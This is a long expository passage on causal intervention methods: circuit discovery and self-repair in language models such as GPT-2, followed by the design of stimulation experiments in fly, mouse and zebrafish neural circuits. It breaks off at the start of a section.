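Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind one simple task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the *indirect object*. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

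They worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. They first found the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and so on. This led to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | detect that "John" has already appeared |
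| Previous token heads and induction heads (two classes) | together, detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition heads | direct the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

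To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves information about grammar but removes information about which name repeats. With only the circuit intact, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

Matching the intact model was an easy test, since a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the circuit and the model still matched after removing the same heads from both. A circuit that omits a redundant part fails this test, because only the model can fall back on that part.

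The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not test them all. They found only small mismatches when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. But when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the mismatch as large as possible, they found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

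The search also excluded the perceptrons. Silencing any one of them, except the first, had little effect on the task, but silencing all eleven after the first made the model unable to do it. Eleven perceptrons can be silenced in only 2,048 combinations, so testing every combination would have been feasible.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues silenced all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers labelled the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. Four of these had behaved much like ordinary name movers before the intervention, while the other four had attended to the names in different ways.

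This compensation is faster than the finches' recovery because it happens within a single run, without changing the model's connections, as in the balanced networks that Barrett and colleagues modelled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it *self-repair* and distinguishes it from *erasure*, in which a later component cancels an earlier one's output. Removing the earlier component leaves the final output unchanged under both self-repair and complete erasure, but the output contains the signal only under self-repair.

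#### How much of the effect comes back

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of one task. A head's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

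If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied self-repair, in which later components compensate when an attention head is removed. It found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in the later layers. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

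Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from *normalisation*, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its size. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, and removing a head that contributes 0.5 also makes the divisor 2% smaller. With the old divisor, the logit would fall to 14.5. The smaller divisor multiplies this by about 1.02, giving 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. By the formula, the self-repair is 0.29, although no other head or neuron has changed what it does.

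Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct answer's score, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.6. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.4. The neuron has only stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there, but the smaller drop makes it look as if the neuron compensated for the missing head. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a *counterweight*.

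Removing part of a circuit once can't show whether another part was already counteracting it or a backup switched on after the removal, because both reduce the damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict.

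They measured each change to these neurons as a *dose*. A dose of +1 is the neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's value is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then a value of 5 is a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of about −1.7, a larger change than giving it its value from the false statement. Two experiments that both "remove" a neuron can therefore change it by very different amounts.

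The contribution of a later component that switches on as a backup should stay flat and then rise at some dose, while a counterweight's should change along a straight line. Of 81 later neurons and other directions of activity, 68 had a reliable slope, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays that pass the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so the lines don't reliably predict the effects of larger changes.

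In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair happens without anything switching on, but weaker evidence for a single explanation, since three of the ten heads did not fit. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words for true and false, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

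Redundancy can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied two heads in a very small model, Pythia-14M, that help it distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, silencing both heads did much more damage to the model's internal representations than silencing either one. By the end of training, silencing one particular head did nearly as much damage as silencing both. A researcher who tested single heads would have underestimated that head early on but not later.

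### Causes that patching misses

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two general problems with experiments of this kind. Both arise from the idea that C causes E if E would not have happened without C.

First, this test misses redundant causes, such as units B and C in the three-unit circuit. When both causes act at once, like two rocks that hit a bottle together, philosophers call it *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect first, but the other would have produced it otherwise. Mueller gives backup heads as an example of preemption in language models. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because silencing the first cause reveals the second.

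Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing one makes a measurable difference. But that difference can be small if the effect is near its maximum, and researchers often discard components whose measured effect is below some threshold.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions, which can reveal components that one direction misses. Suppose the answer needs either B or C, and both are active on the first prompt and inactive on the second. Copying B's inactive value into the first run doesn't change the answer, because C is still active. Copying B's active value into the second run does change it, which reveals B. If the answer needs both B and C, only copying an inactive value into the first run reveals them.

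This remedy fails for the behaviour that needs A and either B or C. In the first run, switching off B or C alone changes nothing. In the second, switching on B or C alone also changes nothing, because A is inactive. Finding their role requires changing two units at once. Mueller considers a greedy search, which picks the most useful unit at each step, a reasonable compromise when there are too many combinations to test. But if no single change has any effect, a greedy search has no basis for choosing the first unit.

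#### Dependence that does not pass along a chain

Mueller's second problem is that A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder.

The same thing can happen with three numbers. Let B copy A, and let the output be B − A. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output. But changing A leaves the output at zero, because the change reaches it by two routes that cancel. So even if A affects B and B affects the output, A may not affect the output. It would if every route from A went through B and A could set B to any value, but Mueller thinks such bottlenecks are unlikely at the level of single neurons or heads.

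Researchers have to choose between keeping only units that affect the output and also keeping units that affect other units. Mueller shows that the first option can leave out earlier steps of a computation. An earlier study had found a circuit that Pythia-70M, another small model, uses to continue numbered lists. Its units were *features*, patterns of activity that people can often interpret. One feature in layer 3 represented "the next item in the sequence", but nothing in the circuit explained how the model had computed it.

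Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the readout. The search found features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences. It also found features for citations, probably only because the test text contained many citations. More varied text would help remove such features. Mueller also recommends testing circuits on held-out data that differ from the original data in controlled ways.

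### Many explanations for one behaviour

An exhaustive search for circuits may still find more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

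Next, they tried to describe each circuit as a combination of logic gates. The circuits had about 536 valid descriptions each on average, or 45,543 in total. A circuit can have so many because a neuron's activity rarely corresponds to only one gate. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if only values above 1.5 do.

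Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's intermediate steps should. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 different perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on an intervention test does not show which of two algorithms a network uses.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one description. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, but only up to four gates.

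These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A working circuit plus a neuron that makes no difference counts as a second circuit, although few people would call it a rival explanation. XOR also has only four input patterns, so many circuits can match all of them. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many, though they may differ only in those layers.

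Large language models may have fewer alternative circuits because they use the same units for many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues point out that this would need to be shown. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a large language model's circuit non-unique if a different circuit preserves the model's performance equally well on the same prompts, and strongly non-unique if the two also share few connections.

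Circuits that agree on the tested prompts may disagree on others, so predicting the model's answers to new prompts requires knowing which circuit the model relies on. To change a single answer, any of several working circuits will do.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified version of a model can pass every test on familiar data and still fail on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep, to predict which bracket closes an earlier one. The models were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfect on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on sequences with deeper nesting than in training.

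Friedman and colleagues then simplified the numbers that determine what the second layer's attention head attends to, keeping only the four dimensions that best captured their variation on training data. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost all correct. The discarded dimensions were therefore important for new patterns, though they had mattered little on familiar ones.

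Simplifying a model can make it look better than it is. Forcing an attention head to attend to only one earlier bracket produced a simplified model that did slightly better than the original on deeply nested sequences. Someone using the simplified model to predict the original's mistakes would have expected too few.

Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps varied by type of prediction. They seemed largest where the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many nearby clues contributed.

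The indirect-object circuit did better on one test: it led to a correct prediction about sentences outside the original set. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name repeats, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra mention of John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. But when both names were repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

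### Do circuits carry over to other prompts?

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They made several versions of each of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or changing them from active to passive. They found a circuit for each version, then checked whether it worked as well on another version of the task as that version's own circuit did.

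| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to containers | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the pairs transferred in both directions, but in 95% at least one circuit worked on the other version. A one-way transfer can mean that one circuit contains most of the other. "Failure" means any loss larger than the measurement noise, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In the container task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found for the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on questions about that object but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

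Finding a circuit on more varied prompts does not necessarily solve this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the container task in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the container task, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with every component patched. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on containers. But 70% of its connections came from one separate circuit or the other, but not both, so it was largely two mechanisms in one diagram, which its high scores on both tasks did not show.

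One proposal is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt instead. Its indirect-object circuits clustered by sentence format, although many of the signals between heads were the same across formats. The 2022 circuit is therefore better understood as describing how GPT-2 small handles one family of sentences than as the way language models find indirect objects.

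#### Where circuits did transfer

Some grammatical circuits carry over well to new kinds of sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how a model makes a verb agree with a singular or plural subject. Patching the circuit with activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number produced 83% of the change that switching the whole sentence would have. This figure stayed the same when an adjective was added to the subject. The circuit also worked on other sentence patterns and on natural sentences, but adding an adverb before the verb disrupted it. Activations from other patterns worked in the simplest sentences, but activations from the simplest sentences did not work in other patterns.

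*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà in which Gemma 2B used much the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish, with a shared signal for whether the subject was singular or plural.

*Discursive Circuits* (2025) studied relations between statements, such as one explaining another. Circuits found on one collection of annotated text also worked on collections annotated under different theories. With about 200 connections, they worked nearly as well as circuits found on those collections. On the hardest collection, circuits with 100 connections reached only 50% of the full effect.

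#### Using a circuit to predict failures

A known circuit may also help predict when a model will fail on a new input. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. The median model solved 87% of the sums in digits, but only 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

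For each model, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of perceptron units that mattered most for sums written in digits. They did the same for each language and compared the sets. English shared about a quarter of its units with digits, and Spanish and Italian shared less. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish, but the trend in Italian could have been due to chance.

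A model's use of its digit circuit also helped predict whether it would answer individual sums in words correctly. Its answer was almost always wrong when it used the circuit little, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it used the circuit heavily. Using the circuit therefore seems nearly necessary for a correct answer, but not sufficient.

De Varda and colleagues compared this with a simpler signal, how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English and 5.3% in Spanish, while the simpler signal explained 11.9% and 20.4%. The circuit still added some information that the simpler signal lacked, but the simpler signal is a better starting point for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust.

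## Choosing stimulations with a wiring diagram or a model

Researchers can run a language model on as many prompts as they can pay for. In an animal, they may have time for only a couple of thousand stimulations in a session, and the light they use can heat and damage tissue. They can learn more from each stimulation if they already know something about the circuit, such as which neurons share synapses or roughly how activity spreads.

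### Random light as an instrument

The fruit fly's wiring diagram gives the number of synapses from each neuron to every other neuron, but not how strongly one neuron affects another in a living fly. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, 2024) call a map of these effects an *effectome* and propose a way to measure it. In their model, the effectome is a table of weights. Each neuron's activity is the weighted sum of all the neurons' activity one time step earlier, plus the effect of any stimulation and some noise.

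Recordings alone can give the wrong weights when two neurons share an input that nobody recorded. Suppose a slow signal Z drives neurons X and Y, which have no connection, while a randomly flickering laser L drives only X:

X = L + Z and Y = Z

Let L and Z be independent, each with a variance of 1. Predicting Y from X by ordinary regression gives a weight of cov(X, Y) / var(X) = 1/2, where cov is the covariance. A longer recording doesn't correct this. Comparing both neurons with the laser does:

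effect of X on Y = cov(L, Y) / cov(L, X) = 0 / 1 = 0

If X did affect Y with a weight of 0.5, this formula would give 0.5, while regression would give 1.

The laser is an *instrumental variable*, meaning that it influences Y only through X and is unrelated to anything else that influences Y. The experimenter generates the flicker at random, so it doesn't depend on the fly's brain activity. The first condition could fail, for example if the light also activated an unrecorded neuron that influences Y. The formula would then attribute that neuron's effect to X. An experimenter who stimulates several neurons at once also needs an independent flicker for each, because with a shared flicker there is no way to tell which neuron caused a response.

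### The wiring diagram as a starting estimate

Pospisil and colleagues simulated a brain with 121,327 neurons, which allows about 15 billion direct effects. About 0.01% of neuron pairs in the fly form a synapse, which leaves about 1.5 million direct effects, or an average of about 12 per neuron. Without the wiring diagram, the experimenter has to estimate more than 120,000 effects for each stimulated neuron. Nearly all of these are zero, but noise makes each estimate slightly wrong, and the errors add up.

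The wiring diagram enters as a *Bayesian prior*, an expected value for each effect together with a variance that expresses how uncertain it is. The expected value is proportional to the number of synapses, and is positive if they excite and negative if they inhibit. The variance is large for connected pairs and very small for unconnected ones. For a single effect, the final estimate is an average of the measured and expected values, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

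estimate = (measured / v + expected / p) / (1 / v + 1 / p)

Here v is the variance of the measurement and p that of the prior. Suppose a short recording gives an effect of 0.5 with v = 1, and a recording 10,000 times as long gives 0.5 with v = 0.0001:

| Synapses | Expected | p | Estimate, short recording | Estimate, long recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| many | 1 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

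The prior removes most of the noise from unconnected pairs, but enough data can still overrule it.

The simulation stimulated one neuron while recording all the others. At every recording length, the squared error was at least ten times lower with the prior than without it. Without the prior, squared error is roughly inversely proportional to recording time, so reaching the same accuracy would take at least ten times as much recording. With the longest recordings, estimates made with the prior explained most of the variation in the true effects, while those made without it were still less accurate than assigning every effect the average value.

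Pospisil and colleagues took the wiring diagram from one adult female fly and simulated everything else. The simulated effects were random variations on the prior, so every pair without synapses had a true effect of zero. They also chose a neuron with more targets than usual and tuned the noise and light by hand to get reasonably fast results, and they acknowledge that many other settings would be slow. A large saving remained when they gave connected pairs the wrong expected values, because most of the saving comes from the unconnected pairs.

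A real experiment would have to record the voltage of selected neurons, stimulate them independently and match each one to the wiring diagram. All the necessary techniques existed in 2024, but nobody had combined them in the fly.

#### Which neurons to start with

Stimulating every neuron in one experiment is probably infeasible, so Pospisil and colleagues used the wiring diagram to choose which ones to stimulate first. They looked for *eigenvectors*, which in the simplest case are patterns of activity that keep their shape while their size changes by a fixed factor at each step. After ten steps, a pattern shrinks to 35% of its original size if the factor is 0.9, and to 0.1% if it is 0.5. The neurons in the longest-lasting patterns are likely to have the largest total effect on the brain.

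These patterns involve few neurons. In the ten strongest, about 50 neurons on average made up 75% of a pattern. The number was about 500 for patterns ranked 10th to 100th and about 1,500 for those ranked 100th to 1,000th. The strongest pattern corresponded to a small visual circuit that another study had already analysed, and simulations suggested that the circuit compares motion seen by the two eyes.

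This ranking assumes that synapse counts are proportional to effects and that all neurons receive equally strong random input. It also doesn't identify a few circuits that explain most of the activity, because the 1,000th pattern's factor is still about a tenth of the largest.

Wiring diagrams have led to successful experiments on particular circuits. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe two types of neuron in the fly's visual system. Each receives input from one group of object-detecting neurons and inhibits the other group. This wiring suggested that the two types work as a switch, which the fly's internal state might control. Experimenters later triggered aggression with light and found that the aggression depended on this switch.

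### Inputs that excite every direction of activity

An experimenter without a wiring diagram can still choose stimulations that reveal more. Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, use a linear model:

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + ξ(t)

Here x(t) is the activity of all the units at step t, and A contains the effects of the units on one another. The stimulation is u(t), B describes how it enters each unit, and ξ(t) is noise. The experimenter knows u and B, records x, and chooses the A that best predicts each step from the one before. For a long recording of T steps, the expected squared error in A is approximately

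error = (N / T) × Σ 1/μᵢ

N is the total variance of the noise, and each μᵢ is the variance of activity in one direction. A direction is a pattern of change, such as two units rising together or one rising while the other falls.

If activity varies little in some direction, the recording contains little evidence of what a change in that direction would cause, and noise hides most of it. Suppose the variances in three directions are 10, 1 and 0.01. The error is proportional to the sum of their reciprocals, 0.1 + 1 + 100 = 101.1. Doubling the largest variance lowers this sum only to 101.05, but raising the smallest to 1 lowers it to 2.1, which cuts the error by a factor of 48. Stimulation should therefore excite the directions in which activity normally varies least.

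Ogino and colleagues give an example with a lasting 10 Hz oscillation and a 40 Hz oscillation that soon dies out. Estimating A from an unstimulated recording leads to large errors in the part that produces the 40 Hz oscillation. A single pulse restarts that oscillation and makes the estimate more accurate.

#### Frequency and location

Repeated stimulation has the largest effect when its frequency matches one at which the system tends to oscillate. Suppose an oscillation keeps 90% of its size from one step to the next. If every stimulation arrives in time with the oscillation, the effects add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the effect of one stimulation. If successive stimulations work against each other, the total is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53 times the effect of one.

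In a simulated system with a 10 Hz oscillation, a 10 Hz input gave the smallest error. In another with oscillations at 10 and 20 Hz, an input with both frequencies worked better than either frequency alone, and better than an input of the same total energy spread evenly over all frequencies.

To test where to stimulate, Ogino and colleagues gave a pulse to each unit in turn in a network of eight. The error was smallest when they pulsed the hub, the unit with the strongest total outgoing connections, and second smallest when they pulsed the unit with the next strongest. A pulse to a hub spreads widely and so excites many directions. But in this network, the patterns that decayed fastest were also concentrated in those two units, so the test doesn't show that a hub would be the best target if those patterns were concentrated elsewhere.

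Better estimates of A also made it easier to tell brain states apart. In a simulation with five states, a classifier given only five time steps of activity identified the correct state 98.2% of the time with stimulation and 67.4% of the time without it. Unstimulated recordings did better than the five-step stimulated ones once they were 10,000 steps long. The next shorter length tested was 1,000 steps, so the crossover may come earlier.

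The best frequency and target depend on A, which the experimenter doesn't know at the start. Ogino and colleagues therefore propose estimating A from unstimulated activity, designing an input for that estimate, and repeating with the improved estimate. In a simulation with 32 units, the first designed input reduced the error substantially and the second reduced it further. Starting with an input spread over all frequencies gave a better first estimate than starting without stimulation.

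#### The reviewers' reservations

All of these results come from simulations that follow the linear model. eLife's assessment called the theoretical principles "solid" but the study "incomplete", because the study didn't examine what happens when the model is wrong. The reviewers also wrote that the derivation of the error formula skipped important steps. They asked for clearer instructions on how to construct the inputs and on how often and how long to stimulate.

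They doubted that real brain activity is linear, that its noise is Gaussian and unrelated from one step to the next, or that anyone would know B exactly. They asked how sensitive the method is to errors in these assumptions, but did not ask for a more complex model. Ogino and colleagues promised simulations to test this, but the version published on 9 March 2026 does not include them.

The missing steps may be easy to supply, but if the model is wrong, the estimates could be wrong too, however long the recording is. If an unrecorded input drifts slowly, like Z in the earlier example, the noise at one step resembles the noise at the next. Part of the drift then shows up in the least-squares estimates as effects between units. The instrumental-variable method avoids this error because the random light is unrelated to the drift.

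The formula also favours strong stimulation, because the variance a pulse adds grows with the square of its strength. Ogino and colleagues acknowledge that safety limits how strong a pulse can be. Strong stimulation can also push a circuit out of the range where a linear model fits, which is one reason Pospisil and colleagues recommend using as little light as possible.

### Choosing each stimulation from earlier results

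*Active learning* means using the results so far to design the next experiment. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this in experiments where shaped laser light activates a chosen group of neurons at once. The paper uses four recordings from mouse motor cortex, each with 500 to 700 neurons and about 2,000 stimulations in 25 minutes. Each stimulation activated one of 100 randomly selected groups of 10 to 20 neurons.

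The method describes the responses with a table H, which gives the total effect of stimulating each neuron on every other. For 663 neurons, H has 439,569 entries. The method assumes that H has low *rank*, meaning that the neurons' responses depend on only a small number of weighted sums of the stimulation. With rank 35, they depend on 35 such sums, and H has only 45,185 free numbers, about a tenth of the number of entries. Models of activity built from low-rank tables predicted the recordings about as well as models without this restriction.

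Stimulations that leave all the sums that matter at zero waste time, so after each round the method fits H to the results so far and uses half of the next round's stimulations to vary the sums that seem to matter. The other half cover all directions, in case the early estimate is wrong. Each round is twice as long as the one before.

Wagenmaker and colleagues first tested this on simulated circuits they had fitted to the mouse recordings. In three of the four datasets, random stimulation needed 1.5 to 2 times as many trials to reach the same accuracy.

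They then tested the method on the real recordings. Since these stimulations had already been done, the method could only choose the order in which to reveal trials from 80 of the groups, and the fitted model then predicted responses to the other 20. In many cases the method needed fewer trials than a random order did, at best about half as many, but in the worst case it had no advantage. They expect a larger reduction in a live experiment, where the method could choose from far more than 100 groups. This is plausible, but such an experiment could also include stimulations that the linear model fits less well.

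#### Spending trials on uncertain responses

Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, use a different approach in young zebrafish. They record only whether each neuron responds to a stimulation, and estimate the probability that it does. If it has responded S times in T trials, the estimate is (S + 1) / (T + 2). The next stimulation goes to the target whose effects are most ambiguous. For each responding neuron, the ambiguity score is

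(1 − 2 × |estimate − 0.5|) × variance of the estimate

The score for a target adds up a contribution from each responding neuron. A neuron that responded in all of eight trials has an estimate of 0.9 and adds about 0.0016. One that responded in four of eight has an estimate of 0.5 and adds about 0.023, or 14 times as much. Scoring targets this way can also direct trials to connections that are simply unreliable. A neuron that responded in 40 of 80 trials still adds 0.003, although its response probability is already fairly well known.

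Their method also uses activity recorded before any stimulation to predict which targets will have uncertain effects. In simulations without these recordings, choosing targets by ambiguity score produced a more accurate map than stimulating them in a fixed order. Thompson sampling, another adaptive method, did worse than the fixed order. It was designed to find the option with the highest reward, not to measure every option accurately.

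Morra and colleagues also tested combinations. Five targets allow 31 combinations, and they used the 21 that were not pairs, with 12 trials each. They combined their method with compressed sensing, which assumes that few connections matter. With 5% of the trials, or about 13, this came closer than the three alternatives to the map based on all 252. But at least eight of the 21 combinations were missing from those 13 trials. Without the pairs, it is also impossible to tell directly whether an unexpected response to three targets comes from two of them or needs all three.

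As in the mouse study, the method chose from trials the experimenters had already recorded. It also assumes that every stimulation activates its target. If a stimulation fails, the method counts the missing responses as evidence against a connection.

### Targets for a desired change

A clinician may want to change what a circuit does more than to map it. With this goal, Venkatesh and colleagues cut connections that carried information about race or gender in artificial networks. They used artificial networks because they could not find comprehensive enough recordings from the relevant brain regions. They eventually hope to correct harmful biases in the brain's reward circuit without disturbing its other functions. Such biases may contribute to addiction and depression.

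They measured two flows of information along each connection, a harmful one about the protected attribute and a useful one about the correct answer. An experimenter can then look for connections where the harmful flow is large and the useful flow is small. Two units may carry a message only jointly, as when the message is 1 if exactly one of them is active, so the measure considers what each unit adds to every possible subset of the others in its layer. With 20 units in a layer, that is 524,288 subsets per unit. Choosing targets this way can therefore bring back the problem of too many combinations, though they take computing time rather than experiments.

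*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* treats the choice of targets as a test of understanding. Someone who has reverse engineered a circuit should be able to write a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that produces it. Each intervention changes what one unit computes at one moment. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, no program can find these interventions for every circuit and every desired behaviour, however long it runs. It also gives small examples where they can be found, including a toy version of the reward circuit.

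### How effects combine

The linear designs need fewer experiments mostly because they assume that the effect of stimulating a group of neurons is the sum of its members' effects. There are about 2.5 × 10^20 ways to choose ten neurons from 500, so without some such assumption, results from 80 groups would be almost no help in predicting the effects of stimulating the others.

The mouse recordings provide some evidence that effects add up, because the linear models predicted responses to groups of neurons they had not been fitted to. They also did better than a nonlinear network, though Wagenmaker and colleagues note that this may be because the network was hard to tune. But the new groups were the same size as the old ones and came from the same sessions, so the result doesn't show that effects still add up when 100 neurons are active or when the mouse is doing something else. As with mild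 perturbations in the worm, a linear model can be accurate near the tested states but miss a threshold farther away.

A wiring diagram is limited in a different way, because synapse counts alone don't show how a neuron combines its inputs. Suppose neurons A and B each form 20 excitatory synapses onto neuron C. If C has a low threshold, either A or B can make it fire, but if C has a high threshold, both must be active.

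Pospisil and colleagues studied this dependence on state with a more realistic model, in which one neuron's effect on another changes with their voltages. Their method estimates the effect of a small change in the current state, so the measured strengths may not apply in other states. But in this model, neurons without a synapse between them have no direct effect on each other in any state. A wiring diagram therefore rules out the same pairs even when the animal does something new, as long as neurons communicate only through the mapped synapses.

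Kyllmann and Keesey note that synapse counts leave out other ways neurons communicate, including gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically, and neuromodulators. They also note that a wiring diagram shows one brain at one moment, while synapses change with experience. In the worm, the neuron RID strongly affected neurons that the wiring diagram suggested would not respond.

Even so, a wiring diagram can greatly reduce the number of interactions to test. If each fly neuron has 12 inputs, there are 66 pairs of inputs that could interact directly at that neuron, instead of 7.4 billion pairs from the whole brain. Across all 121,327 neurons, that makes about 8 million possible interactions. An experimenter still has to stimulate both inputs together to measure an interaction.

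## Sampling combinations when few interactions matter

An experimenter measuring the interaction between two units can change other units in the same test. In one design, the experimenter silences a random half of the units in each test and, after all the tests, works out which units and interactions explain the results. If only a few interactions matter, this takes far fewer tests than there are combinations of units.

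### One term for every set of units

The *Walsh–Hadamard expansion* writes any response to silencing n units as a sum of 2^n terms, one for each set of units:

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

Here f(S) is the response when the units in S are silent. The sum runs over every set T, including the empty one, and |S ∩ T| is the number of units in T that are silent. The sum adds F(T) if that number is even and subtracts it if odd. To find F(T), the experimenter multiplies each of the 2^n responses by its sign for T and takes the average.

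Take a behaviour that needs either B or C:

| B | C | Behaviour | Sign for B | Sign for C | Sign for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 | + | + | + |
| silenced | active | 1 | − | + | − |
| active | silenced | 1 | + | − | − |
| silenced | silenced | 0 | − | − | + |

The average response is 3/4. The term for B is (1 − 1 + 1 − 0)/4 = 1/4, the term for C is also 1/4, and the term for the pair is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −1/4. With both units silent, the sum is 3/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which is the correct response.

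B has its own term even though silencing B alone changes nothing, because C is already silent in half of the combinations, and in those the behaviour depends on B. Random combinations can therefore reveal redundant units that are missed when units are silenced one at a time.

The number of terms that matter depends on how the response is written. If the behaviour also needs A, the earlier expression for the loss, a + bc − abc, has only three terms, whereas all eight Walsh–Hadamard terms are non-zero. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) still prefer the Walsh–Hadamard form in *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions in language models, because noise affects it less. With ten units, the earlier form calculates a pair's interaction from just four of the 1,024 responses. The Walsh–Hadamard term averages over all 1,024, but it describes the pair's effect across all those combinations, in most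 of which several other units are silent.

### Fewer tests than terms

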